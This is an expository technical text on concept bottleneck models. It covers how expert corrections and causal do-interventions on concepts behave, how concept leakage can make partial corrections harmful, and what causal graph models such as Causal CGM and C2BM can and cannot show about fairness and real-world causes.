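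Missing concepts limit what corrections can achieve. In one version of the robot task, the concept set lists the six foot shapes that appear in the training images, but the formula depends on whether the foot is pointy or flat. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of four other foot shapes. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so correcting them shows only that the foot has none of the six shapes. *Measuring What Matters* reports that a CBM with every concept corrected classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

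Concept embedding models can pass extra information from the image to the task predictor, which might have made up for the gap. To test this, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the foot embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet. It distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy, so the embeddings did contain the missing information. But a classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's own task predictor also generalized poorly to unfamiliar feet and made little use of the information.

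### The case for benign leakage

Researchers have mostly treated leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model needs leakage to supply the missing information if it is to be accurate. For him, the practical question is how to keep leakage from interfering with corrections.

He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. R denotes all the residuals together.

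- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything the input can add about the label beyond the concepts.
- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The overwritten part contributes as much about the label as the true concept would.

To encourage sufficiency, he adds L_int, the task loss after correcting every concept, to the training objective. With the true concepts and the residuals as input, the lowest average loss any task predictor can reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The data fix H(Y | C), so training can lower this minimum only by raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction replaces exactly the concept part and that the task predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum.

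Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it comes as a by-product, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true value of a concept is always available in one place during the full-correction step, reading it there is simpler than storing a second copy in the residuals.

His experiments support this. In earlier work, hybrid models, which have unlabelled neurons beside the concept neurons, had responded poorly to corrections. The one he trained, with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons, responded well when L_int had a strong weight. Before any corrections, its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM with the same 22 concepts, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the CBM did. Even an ordinary network with no training on concepts became correctable when he designated 22 of its neurons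 as stand-ins for the concepts and trained it with L_int.

He also compared which inputs the task predictors weighted most heavily. For each species, the hybrid model and the independent CBM shared an average of 4.3 of their top five inputs. Two independent CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid model without L_int shared 2.0 with the independent CBM. This is good evidence that L_int makes the model use its concepts much as a CBM does. It is weaker evidence about the 500 other neurons, since many small weights can add up to a large influence.

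Espinosa Zarlenga presents the two conditions for benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for successful corrections. The effect of a correction also depends on the task predictor, and the conditions describe only the representation.

### How a true correction can do harm

In October 2026, a team that included Espinosa Zarlenga proved how wide this gap can be. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, start by defining harm. Let S be the set of concepts that a user corrects, ĉ⁽ˢ⁾ the concept list after those corrections, and z the residual, which stays as it was. The expected task loss after the corrections is

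R_S = E[L(y, f(ĉ⁽ˢ⁾, z))]

and the *intervention harm* is the change from the loss without corrections:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

An intervention is harmful if η(S) > 0. Because η(S) is an average over inputs, an intervention can count as safe and still worsen some individual answers.

By their Theorem 1, for any ε > 0 and any M > 0, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and has a sufficiency gap below ε, but for which correcting the concept causes harm greater than M.

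The proof constructs an example with one known concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The symbol ⊕ means "differs from": a ⊕ b is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal. With particular numbers, the example works like this:

- The true label is Y = C + 3U.
- The encoder's prediction Ĉ is wrong with probability 0.1.
- The residual is Z = Ĉ ⊕ U, so it records whether the missing factor differs from the *predicted* concept.
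- The task predictor recovers the missing factor as Ĉ ⊕ Z and answers Ĉ + 3(Ĉ ⊕ Z).

Suppose an input has C = 1, U = 1 and a true label of 4, but the encoder wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0. Then Z = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The task predictor correctly computes the missing factor as 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, but it outputs 0 + 3 = 3, which is 1 below the true label.

Now an expert corrects the concept to 1. The residual is still 1, so the task predictor wrongly computes the missing factor as 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and answers 1 + 0 = 1 instead of 4. The model had encoded the missing factor using the original concept value, so the predictor could no longer decode it correctly after the correction. If the model had recomputed Z from the corrected concept, it would have answered 4.

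The squared error on such inputs rises from 1 to 9. They make up a tenth of all cases and the rest are unaffected, so the expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a harm of 0.8. Replacing the 3 with ever larger numbers increases the harm without limit. A more accurate encoder shrinks the sufficiency gap, but a still larger multiplier can restore the harm.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the harm in its example is less severe than "arbitrarily large" suggests. The correction leaves the share of wrong answers at 10% and changes only the size of the mistakes. The multiplier that enlarges the mistakes also spreads out the labels. If p is the encoder's error rate, the harm stays below 4p times the variance of the labels, so relative to that variance it vanishes as the sufficiency gap closes. The example still shows that a correction can make predictions worse even when the model has nearly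 all the information it needs and stores the concept in the right place. This can happen simply because how the task predictor uses the residual depends on the concept value, which the expert then changes.

### Correcting some concepts or all of them

L_int trains a model for the case where the user corrects all known concepts. Verghese and colleagues point out that users rarely do this, since a model may have hundreds of concepts. They distinguish *endpoint harm*, which occurs after correcting all known concepts, from *partial harm*, which occurs after correcting only some. L_int does not directly constrain partial harm.

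A model would be safe at every stage if correcting one more concept never increased the expected loss, whatever the user had already corrected. Verghese and colleagues turn this requirement into a second training term, the *monotonic* objective:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)]

If a correction raises the loss on an example from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.2, and if it lowers the loss to 0.3, the penalty is zero. Each training batch uses only a few randomly sampled steps, from early, middle and late in a correction sequence, because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the number of concepts. The penalty can change the residual and the task predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less faithfully.

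They tested both terms on the bird photographs with hybrid models. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts, some more complete than others, from the dataset's 312 attributes, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders for each model.

| Training | Endpoint harm | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful stage | Accuracy before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.0198 | not given here | not given here | 77.94% |
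| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| L_int and L_mono | not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

Harm is measured in task loss. Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts made the predictions worse on average. L_int fixed that, but nine in ten orders of correction still included a stage that was worse than no correction. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by 92.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged. About half of the orders still had a harmful stage, but this count includes any increase in loss, however small, and the remaining increases were tiny.

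Verghese and colleagues also ran simulations in which they controlled how much the label depends on concepts missing from the model. Without the two terms, 84% of the correction orders included a harmful stage. Greater dependence on missing concepts went with more endpoint harm and more harmful orders, but not with a larger maximum partial harm. In the bird experiment, less complete concept sets did worse on all three measures. The simulations covered every correction order and the bird experiment sampled orders at random, so neither isolates the harm a user would encounter when correcting the most uncertain concepts first.

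The two 2026 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a model with an incomplete concept set needs leakage to be accurate, and that training determines whether corrections still work. The later paper adds that a model can perform well when a user corrects every concept but still fail when the user corrects only some of them.

### The corrected list resembles the training data

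Partway through a series of corrections, the task predictor receives a mixture of true and predicted values. These can conflict when concepts usually occur together. Suppose the encoder mistakes a white bird for a black one and predicts a black wing and a black belly. A birdwatcher corrects the wing to white. The task predictor now receives a white wing and a black belly, a combination that may match no species in the training data, so its prediction may be unreliable. On the bird photographs, a standard CBM needed an average of 13 corrections per image to raise accuracy from about 68% to 90%. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute much of this slow progress to the concepts left unchanged.

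Verghese and colleagues note that such mixtures can cause harm even if the concept set is complete. If the set is incomplete, the residual adds another mismatch because it still corresponds to the old concept values. Correcting whole groups of attributes avoids the most obvious contradictions, such as a wing that is both black and white, but not contradictions between body parts.

The *energy-based CBM* is an extreme case in the robot benchmark because it predicts the label from the image until someone intervenes, and from the concepts afterwards. After a single correction, it therefore relies on concepts that are still mostly predicted. In *Measuring What Matters*, its accuracy with the formula's concepts fell from 87.3% to 85.0% after up to one true correction, then reached 91.0% with all concepts corrected. With software-labelled concepts, it fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after up to one correction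 and recovered only to 72.9% with all concepts corrected.

The input can also differ from the training data. In the experiments with noisy photographs, a full correction restored the accuracy of a standard CBM but not that of a concept embedding model, a failure known as *leakage poisoning*. After a partial correction, even a standard CBM still relies on the encoder's predictions from the unfamiliar image for the remaining concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely weaken corrections when the data shift, and his defence of benign leakage does not address that objection. The two conditions and L_int all refer to the training distribution, so a model can satisfy them there and still respond badly to corrections on images from a different hospital or camera.

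## Do-interventions: forcing a concept to a chosen value

When the radiologist sets "bone spur" to 1 for a knee without one, to see how the grade would change, she forces a value that she knows is false. In a model with a causal graph over its concepts, the do-intervention do(C = c) works as follows:

1. Fix concept C at c, whatever the input shows.
2. Disconnect C from its parents, so that changes in them no longer reach it.
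3. Recompute C's *descendants*, meaning every variable that the arrows lead to from C.
4. Leave all other variables as they were, including C's *ancestors*, the variables whose arrows lead to C.

In a standard CBM, no concept feeds into another, so the label is each concept's only descendant and step 3 is a single run of the task predictor. Unless some concepts depend on others, the procedure just overwrites one value.

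A user might run a do-intervention to test whether a model relies on an attribute it should ignore, to ask what it would predict for someone in different circumstances, or to check its fairness. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, point out that fixing a "gender" concept reveals much more about whether a network uses gender when it labels a photograph "doctor" than fixing the brightness of one pixel does.

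Datasets usually don't record the correct output after a do-intervention. A face dataset, for example, has one label per photograph and doesn't include the label the same person would have had with a different attribute. Researchers therefore tend to measure how much the output changes rather than how often it is correct.

### Causal Concept Graph Models

Dominici and colleagues designed the *Causal Concept Graph Model* (Causal CGM) to support both ground-truth interventions and do-interventions, which they present as separate kinds. The model represents both the concepts and the task label as variables v₁, …, vₖ that may depend on one another.

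An encoder uses the input to compute a background term uᵢ for each variable. As in a concept embedding model, this term consists of two vectors, one for "true" and one for "false". It carries details of the particular image that the graph leaves out, which is the role of Uᵢ in an SCM.

A matrix A holds the arrows, and its entry aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from vᵢ to vⱼ. The model learns these weights along with everything else. They start from conditional entropies, which measure how uncertain we remain about one label once we know another, and which can differ between the two directions. Training then drops weights below a learned threshold and penalises loops with the term

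tr((I + (β/k)B)ᵏ) − k

where B contains the squared weights, I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the diagonal and β is a positive constant. If two variables feed into each other with weights a and b, and β = 1, the penalty is a²b²/2. Training can bring it to zero only by removing one of the two arrows. In the rare cases where a loop survives, the model deletes its weakest arrow before making predictions.

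While the graph is still being learned, any variable might depend on any other, which makes training circular. The model avoids this by keeping two copies of every variable. It predicts the first copy from the image and the second from the first copies of the other variables. When training the second step, it replaces the first copies with annotated values, so it learns to predict each variable from the true values of its parents. Once the graph has no loops, the model can *unfold* it by predicting the variables without parents from the image, using those to predict their children, and so on along the arrows.

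This structure lowers accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with annotated facial attributes, a Causal CGM predicted 78.2% of all concept and task labels correctly, compared with 79.0% for a standard CBM and 79.6% for an ordinary network.

### Following one intervention through the graph

A figure in the paper shows a do-intervention on a graph of five variables, where v₁ affects v₂, v₂ affects v₃, and v₃ affects v₅. Setting v₂ to 0 can change the downstream variables v₃ and v₅. It does not change v₁, which is upstream, or v₄, which v₂ does not affect. The same figure shows a ground-truth intervention, in which a person replaces a wrong prediction for v₃ with its annotated value. A do-intervention on v₂ can override that correction because it recomputes v₃.

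Inside the model, do(vⱼ = κ) sets vⱼ to κ (0 or 1) and replaces column j of A with zeros. That column holds the weights of all the arrows into vⱼ.

Dominici and colleagues also extracted the equations that a Causal CGM learned on Checkmark, a synthetic dataset with four yes-or-no variables. The model predicts a and b from the input, then computes c as "not b" and d as "a and c". For an input where a and b are both 1, these equations give the following results.

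| Intervention | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| do(b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(c = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting b to 0 changes both c and d. Setting c to 1 changes d but leaves b at 1, even though b and c are never both 1 in the data. The user asked for that combination, and the model doesn't change b to make it more plausible.

The extracted equations omit the background terms, which can change the result for an individual input. As in a concept embedding model, even the vector for a forced value is computed from the image, so it passes details of the image to the children along with that value.

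### What-if questions about one photograph

The encoder performs the abduction step of a counterfactual by inferring the background terms from a particular image. A do-intervention that keeps those terms fixed can therefore answer a what-if question about that image.

In one CelebA example, the model initially predicts that a person is smiling and has high cheekbones, is not attractive, and wears neither lipstick nor heavy makeup. When Dominici and colleagues set "wearing lipstick" to true, the model also predicts "attractive" and "heavy makeup", while "smiling" and "high cheekbones" stay the same. When they also set a separate "makeup" attribute to true, "big lips" is among the predictions that change.

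They present these answers as examples and do not score them. CelebA has no pairs of photographs of the same person that differ only in lipstick. The answers describe how the model connects the attributes annotators assigned, including subjective ones such as "attractive".

The answers also depend on the graph. Dominici and colleagues trained one version of the model that learned its own graph and another that used a graph supplied by a causal discovery algorithm, which infers arrows from the recorded labels. On CelebA the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.2% and 78.4%. In the supplied graph, the arrow runs from "wearing lipstick" to "attractive", as in the example above. In the learned graph it runs the other way, so forcing "wearing lipstick" to true could not change "attractive". Each answer can correctly describe its own model, regardless of which graph is closer to reality.

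A stricter measure of one variable's influence on another is the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, the probability that the effect would be present if someone forced the cause to be true and absent if they forced it to be false. In the part of the learned CelebA graph that the paper shows, "heavy makeup" has the strongest influence on "wearing lipstick" by this measure. The data often determine only a range for this probability, and the paper plots the upper end, so the true influence may be weaker.

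### Blocking the path between two concepts

Fixing a variable disconnects it from its causes, so it can no longer pass on their influence. Dominici and colleagues call this use of a do-intervention *blocking*. In their five-variable graph, v₂ affects v₅ only through v₃, so if a user fixes v₃ at 1, changing v₂ no longer affects v₅. In the Checkmark equations, fixing c at 1 makes d equal to a, whatever the value of b.

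To check that one variable cannot influence another, one can fix all of the first variable's children, then change the first variable and see whether the second responds. Sometimes reading the graph is enough. If gender is not an ancestor of the label, no intervention on gender can change the label. Suppose instead that a model predicts income from gender and then heart attack risk from income. A user who finds this path can delete the arrow from gender to income. A do-intervention on income would be more drastic, because it removes every arrow into income.

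The usual measure of such an influence is the *causal concept effect* (CaCE), which for a yes-or-no concept C and label Y is

CaCE = P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(C = 0))

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) estimates this by editing photographs. A generative model removes the glasses from a face, and the researchers compare the classifier's outputs for the two versions. In one example, the probability of "woman" differed by 0.48 (0.88 against 0.40). In another, from a dataset with only a mild 60–40 bias, it differed by 0.02. Dominici and colleagues instead change the concept's value inside the model, leaving the photograph unchanged.

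They tested blocking on randomly chosen pairs of connected concepts. For each pair, they measured the parent's effect on the final label before and after fixing the child. The table gives both effects in percentage points. The dSprites dataset consists of simple drawings of hearts and squares.

| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.4 → 27.8 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 5.5 |
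| Concept embedding model | 11.6 → 11.9 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 16.2 → 0 | 34.1 → 0 | 0.04 → 0 |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | 21.0 → 0 | 29.0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the parent's value doesn't enter the calculation once no path remains between the parent and the label. The experiment is a useful check that the software does what the graph implies, but it doesn't show anything new about the data. On CelebA with the learned graph, there was almost no effect to remove.

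In the two flat models, every concept has its own arrow to the label, so fixing one concept cannot block another's effect. The small changes in the other concepts' effects probably come from the shape of the sigmoid. Raising a score by 2 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if the score starts at 0, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 if it starts at 2. Fixing one concept shifts the starting score, which changes how much the other concepts affect the probability.

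The effect sizes in the Causal CGMs also need some caution, because training included a term that rewards larger effects. On dSprites with a learned graph, the average effect between variables was 17.5 points with this term and 6.9 without it. The effect sizes measure how strongly the trained model relies on a concept, which is partly a result of the training objective.

### C2BM and the hiring test

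De Felice and colleagues apply blocking to a fairness problem. Their *causally reliable concept bottleneck model* (C2BM) also arranges concepts in a graph without loops, but the designer supplies the graph before training and intends it to represent real causal mechanisms.

Experts can draw the graph, or an automated procedure can build it. A causal discovery algorithm first uses the data to find which variables are linked, but leaves some links without a direction. A language model then uses retrieved documents to give each undirected link a direction or delete it. The procedure runs each query ten times and keeps the most frequent answer.

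The encoder computes a background vector Uᵢ from the input for each variable. Variables without parents get their values directly from these vectors. Every other variable is a weighted sum of its parents, which a function such as the sigmoid converts to a probability. In a medical example, the equation for shortness of breath is

P(short of breath) = σ(θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × either)

where "either" means that the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are not constants. A *hypernetwork*, a network whose output serves as the weights of another function, computes them from the background vector for shortness of breath, so they differ between patients. This lets a simple sum approximate complicated relationships.

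For one patient in the paper, the weight on bronchitis is positive, but a stronger negative weight on "either" leads the model to predict no shortness of breath. The negative weight is medically odd because "either" represents serious lung disease. De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the results of the true equations, not to recover the equations themselves. A do-intervention on bronchitis replaces its value and recomputes the weighted sum with this patient's weights.

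For the hiring test, they added two invented attributes to CelebA. The scenario is a film role that calls for a pointy nose, with a hiring manager who is biased towards attractive applicants. The new attributes follow these rules:

- Qualified = (Heavy makeup and Wearing lipstick) or Attractive
- Should be hired = Qualified and Pointy nose

"Attractive" can affect "Should be hired" only through "Qualified". De Felice and colleagues measured that effect before and after fixing "Qualified" with a do-intervention. The effect fell to 0.0% only in C2BM. In a standard CBM, it rose from 12.3% to 21.9% with a linear task predictor and changed little, from 12.5% to 11.8%, with a small neural network as the task predictor. In a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together, it fell from 30.9% to 14.8%.

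The flat models would not need "Attractive" if they had the true values of "Qualified" and "Pointy nose". But they use estimates, and "Attractive" provides further evidence when the estimate for "Qualified" is uncertain. Training therefore presumably gives "Attractive" its own weight, which remains when someone sets "Qualified" to a chosen value. With a linear task predictor, a user could remove this direct influence by setting the weight to zero, but the comparison doesn't include this option.

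The second measurement captures what fairness researchers call the *direct effect* of a sensitive attribute. According to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), this effect runs along an arrow from the attribute to the outcome, and one can calculate it by blocking all indirect paths. An indirect path may pass through a *proxy* for the attribute, which counts as discrimination, or through an *explaining* variable, which justifies a difference in outcomes. An expert on the case has to decide which role a variable plays. "Qualified" might be an explaining variable if it recorded acting skill, but here it is largely a proxy for looks. Blocking it leaves only the direct effect of "Attractive", and C2BM has no such effect because it has no arrow from "Attractive" to the outcome.

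Whether blocking makes the decisions fairer depends on the value the user chooses. Suppose two applicants both have pointy noses and wear no makeup, and the annotators labelled only one attractive. "Qualified" is recorded as 1 for that applicant and 0 for the other. If the user fixes "Qualified" at these recorded values, switching "Attractive" on or off changes nothing, so the CaCE is zero, but the rule still hires only the attractive applicant. If the user sets "Qualified" to 1 for both, the rule hires both. Dominici and colleagues describe setting the blocked concepts to their annotated values in their test. This can show that a path is closed, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the annotations already contain.

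The 0.0% also measures only the effect of the concept "Attractive", so the photograph itself could still have an influence. The hypernetwork computes the weights for "Should be hired" from the photograph, and the graph does not prevent these weights from being larger for attractive faces. For example, "Qualified" could be 1 for everyone but have a weight of 2 for an attractive applicant and 1 for another. The model would favour the first applicant, but switching the concept "Attractive" on and off would change neither weight, so the measured effect would still be zero. De Felice and colleagues prove that a C2BM can approximate any function from input to label whatever its graph, so a C2BM could behave this way, and the hiring test cannot detect it.

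Editing the photograph could detect it, because the encoder would then process a changed face. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the parts needed for such a test on CelebA classifiers that predict whether a person is young or attractive. A causal model relates the concepts to one another, and a generative model translates between concepts and images. The result depends on how faithfully the generator draws the new face and on the arrows between concepts in the causal model. The directions of those arrows came from a language model, subject to the researchers' constraint that age and gender be independent.

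## What a do-intervention assumes about the model and the world

Suppose a radiologist changes the "bone spur" concept from 1 to 0, and the model's grade for the knee falls from 3 to 2. This is direct evidence that the model relies on bone spurs when it grades this X-ray, but not that the patient's arthritis would be milder if a surgeon removed the spur.

Both conclusions have the form "do(spur = 0) lowers the grade". In one, the do-operation changes the equations the model computes, and in the other, it changes the equations that describe how arthritis develops.

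### What the model would output

Anyone who has a model has its computation graph and weights, which are what they need to work out what the model would output with a concept forced to some value. The photograph is a common cause that influences every concept, but this isn't an obstacle. A user can run the model twice on the same photograph with different concept values, so the photograph can't explain any difference in the output.

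Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduce CCW-Net in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. CCW-Net freezes an existing trained network and adds an encoder that turns its last hidden layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction captures how the concept appears in this input. A new output layer h receives only these vectors, so nothing outside them can influence the output. Epidemiologists have to argue for this condition when they study people. Rountree and colleagues report only the effects of the model's concepts on its output, and they make no claim about what would follow from changing the input.

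Even at this level, an explanation can mislead. A classifier might report "red plumage" for every cardinal while its answer depends on "crest". CCW-Net's training therefore includes penalties that enforce three requirements:

- *Necessity*: switching on a concept that is absent from the input should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency*: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
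- *Independence*: the contributions of all concepts should add up to the total change from an "empty" input, h(M) − h(0) = Σⱼ [h(0 with Mⱼ) − h(0)], where M is the full set of concept vectors and Mⱼ is the vector for concept j.

The independence requirement discourages rules that need two concepts at once. If the output is 1 only when the wing is red and the beak is curved, each concept contributes 0 alone but the total is 1, so the requirement penalizes the model. If a model met the necessity requirement perfectly, its output would not change when a user forced an absent concept to be present, which is one of the main uses of a do-intervention. Necessity is only one of several weighted terms, so a trained model need not meet it fully. The measured effects are those of the added layers, and the original network's output layer may use the same information differently.

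Dominici and colleagues also confine their claims to the model. They call a model *causally opaque* if its users can't answer interventional and counterfactual questions about how it reaches its answers. Their Causal CGM, which uses a graph of concepts, is meant to remove that opacity, and they distinguish this from discovering causes in the world. In their example, a model predicts smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. It may predict heart attacks well even though, in reality, smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. Forcing "lung cancer" to 0 in this model can change its value for "smoking", which correctly describes how the model behaves but not how the disease works.

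In the equations they extracted from their CelebA model, "heavy makeup" is computed as "smiling and high cheekbones", "attractive" from "heavy makeup", and "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". If we ignore the background terms, setting "smiling" to false sets all three to false. In the world, a person who stops smiling is still wearing lipstick, but an auditor would still want to know that the model uses smiling to predict makeup.

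Training a model twice on the same data can produce different graphs. Dominici and colleagues don't see this as a defect, since a model can reach its answers in many valid ways and users can inspect several models and keep the fairest. They add that if the world is biased, users may want a model that differs from it.

### When the graph is supposed to match the world

De Felice and colleagues call a model *causally reliable* if the structure of its decisions matches the causal mechanisms behind the data. A model can be easy to understand without being causally reliable. For example, a model might predict whether a handwritten number is even from the digit and the colour of the ink. Its reasoning is easy to follow, but the colour doesn't affect whether the number is even.

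For a do-intervention in a model to answer a question about the world, four things have to hold:

- The graph has the right arrows, pointing the right way.
- No hidden variable influences both the forced concept and the outcome.
- Forcing one variable leaves the mechanisms of the others as they were.
- The forced value occurs in the data, in the circumstances that the question is about.

De Felice and colleagues tested the first of these on five published networks whose true arrows they knew. The networks cover lung disease (Asia), proteins in human cells (Sachs), car insurance, patient monitoring (Alarm) and summer hail (Hailfinder). They drew 10,000 records from each network and used their procedure to rebuild its graph. The table counts missing, invented and wrongly directed arrows, including links left without a direction.

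| Network | True arrows | Errors in a standard CBM | Errors after causal discovery | Errors after adding the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

A standard CBM can have more errors than the true network has arrows because its flat graph both includes false arrows and omits true ones. On Asia, it includes five false arrows and omits six true ones.

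A second score in the paper lets us infer the types of error on Sachs. It adds 1/5 for a link without a direction, 1/4 for a missing arrow, 1/3 for a reversed one and 1 for an invented one. Causal discovery scored 3.4 with 17 errors, which is 17 × 1/5, so it found every link but none of the directions. With the language model, the score was 1.83 with seven errors. The only combination that fits is one reversed arrow and six missing ones (1/3 + 6/4). The language model therefore got ten directions right but deleted six real links.

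It had help with those ten, because for Sachs the researchers supplied documents for the language model to search, apparently including the original paper on the network. Without any retrieved text, 12 errors remained instead of 7. A designer with a new problem may not have a paper that describes the answer. Using 100 records instead of 10,000 left 15 errors on Sachs. A newer language model, GPT-5, brought the number down to 3. All these tests had the advantage that the records included every variable in the network. For a real dataset such as CelebA, nobody has a true graph to compare with.

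### What a wrong arrow does to an answer

The rebuilt graph for Asia has one error, a missing arrow from "been in Asia" to "tuberculosis". That is the only arrow out of "been in Asia", so forcing that concept to any value in the rebuilt graph changes nothing else. In the true network, forcing it changes the risk of tuberculosis and, through that, the risk of shortness of breath.

De Felice and colleagues penalize a missing arrow less than an invented one because they consider removing an arrow the more conservative mistake. That seems right if the worry is that a model will exploit a false association. But if someone uses the graph to find out whether gender affects income in reality, a missing arrow gives an effect of exactly zero, which is falsely reassuring.

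A reversed arrow can be just as misleading. Suppose that 30% of people smoke, that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and that nothing else links the two. The overall cancer rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%. If the arrow runs from smoking to cancer, do(smoking = 0) lowers the rate to 1%. If it runs from cancer to smoking, the same intervention leaves the rate at 3.7%, because smoking is then an effect of cancer. Both graphs fit the data perfectly, as Beretta points out for any two correlated variables.

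Task accuracy doesn't reveal such errors. De Felice and colleagues randomly flipped, added or removed arrows in their graphs before training. When they raised the share of altered arrows from 5% to 100%, accuracy fell only from 71.8% to 70.2% on Asia and from 74.0% to 72.4% on Hailfinder. This shows that prediction is robust, as they claim, but also that a C2BM can predict well with a badly wrong graph, so its accuracy is no evidence that its do-interventions describe the world.

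### Hidden common causes

Rain is a common cause in the sprinkler example, but someone who records it can still calculate the effect of the sprinkler from observations alone, using the *adjustment formula*:

P(Wet | do(Sprinkler = s)) = Σᵣ P(Wet | Sprinkler = s, Rain = r) × P(Rain = r)

This calculation treats rainy and dry days separately and weights each case by how common it is. For s = 0 it gives 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.30, the same result as turning the sprinkler off by hand.

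Now suppose nobody recorded the rain. The data show wet ground on 46% of days with the sprinkler off and 100% of days with it on, a difference of 54 percentage points. The true effect is 70 points, and more days of data would not bring the estimate closer to it.

A concept set that leaves out a common cause creates the same problem. Older patients, for example, tend to have more bone spurs and more worn cartilage. If no concept records age, the model's weight on bone spurs will partly reflect age, and removing a spur would help less than the weight suggests. The X-ray may contain signs of age, and a model with background terms could detect them, but its training doesn't force it to separate the effect of age from that of the spur.

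In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) study concepts that are correlated with confounding information in the input. They draw a causal graph that includes the unobserved variables, then remove the confounding with a two-stage regression from the *instrumental variables* literature. In its general form, this technique needs an instrument, which is a variable Z that influences the concept C, has no connection to the hidden factor U, and affects the outcome Y only through C.

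For example, let C = Z + U and Y = 2C + 3U, where Z and U are independent and each has variance 1. The true effect of C on Y is 2. An ordinary regression of Y on C gives 3.5, because U raises C and also raises Y directly. The two-stage version first predicts C from Z, which keeps the part of C that comes from Z and drops the part from U. It then regresses Y on that prediction and gets 2.

Bahadori and Heckerman report that their method removed biases in synthetic and real data and improved the ranking of concepts by their contribution to the explanation, even when the concept set was incomplete. But the correction depends on the assumed graph being right. If the instrument also affects the outcome directly, the second stage gives a wrong answer, and the error may not be visible in the data.

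The C2BM procedure has no equivalent correction. Its causal discovery step assumes that the recorded variables include all the relevant causes, and De Felice and colleagues leave the handling of hidden causes to future work.

Sometimes the misleading association comes from how someone assembled the dataset. De Felice and colleagues coloured every odd digit in a training set green and every even digit red or blue, then reversed the rule in the test set. Causal discovery found a link between colour and parity (odd or even), and the language model deleted it. Every model, including C2BM, still did badly on the test images because the encoders had learned the colour rule. But when they replaced the predicted number with the true one, C2BM's accuracy on parity rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The other models had kept colour as a direct input to parity.

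### Mechanisms that stay the same

The do-operation changes only one equation, but real interventions often affect others too. Surgery to remove a bone spur might also damage the cartilage, and then the equation for cartilage no longer holds. Whether it holds depends on how the surgery is done, which a concept such as "bone spur = 0" doesn't specify.

A do-intervention can also give a wrong result because of the model's equations, even when the graph is right and there is no hidden cause. De Felice and colleagues say that their approximate equations, together with the graph, are sufficient for reliable interventions, but their own example of a curved relationship gives some reason to doubt this. The true relationship is V₂ = e^V₁, which the model represents as V₂ = θV₁, computing the weight θ from the input for each case. For a case with V₁ = 1, the right weight is e, or about 2.72. If an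 intervention then forces V₁ to 2, the input doesn't change, so the model keeps a weight that was right only for the original V₁. It gives 2.72 × 2 ≈ 5.4, while the correct value is e² ≈ 7.4.

Yes-or-no concepts have a version of this problem. For a patient without bronchitis, the model's value for "bronchitis" is close to 0, so the weight on it hardly affects the prediction and training hardly tests it. When someone sets "bronchitis" to 1 for this patient, the prediction depends on a weight the model learned mostly from patients who had bronchitis, and no record of this patient can confirm that the weight is right for them.

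### Values that occur in the data

The adjustment formula worked for turning the sprinkler off, but turning it on requires P(Wet | Sprinkler = 1, Rain = 1). The sprinkler never runs in the rain, so we can't estimate that probability from recorded days, however many we have. We can answer the question in this example only because the equation for wet ground happens to cover that case.

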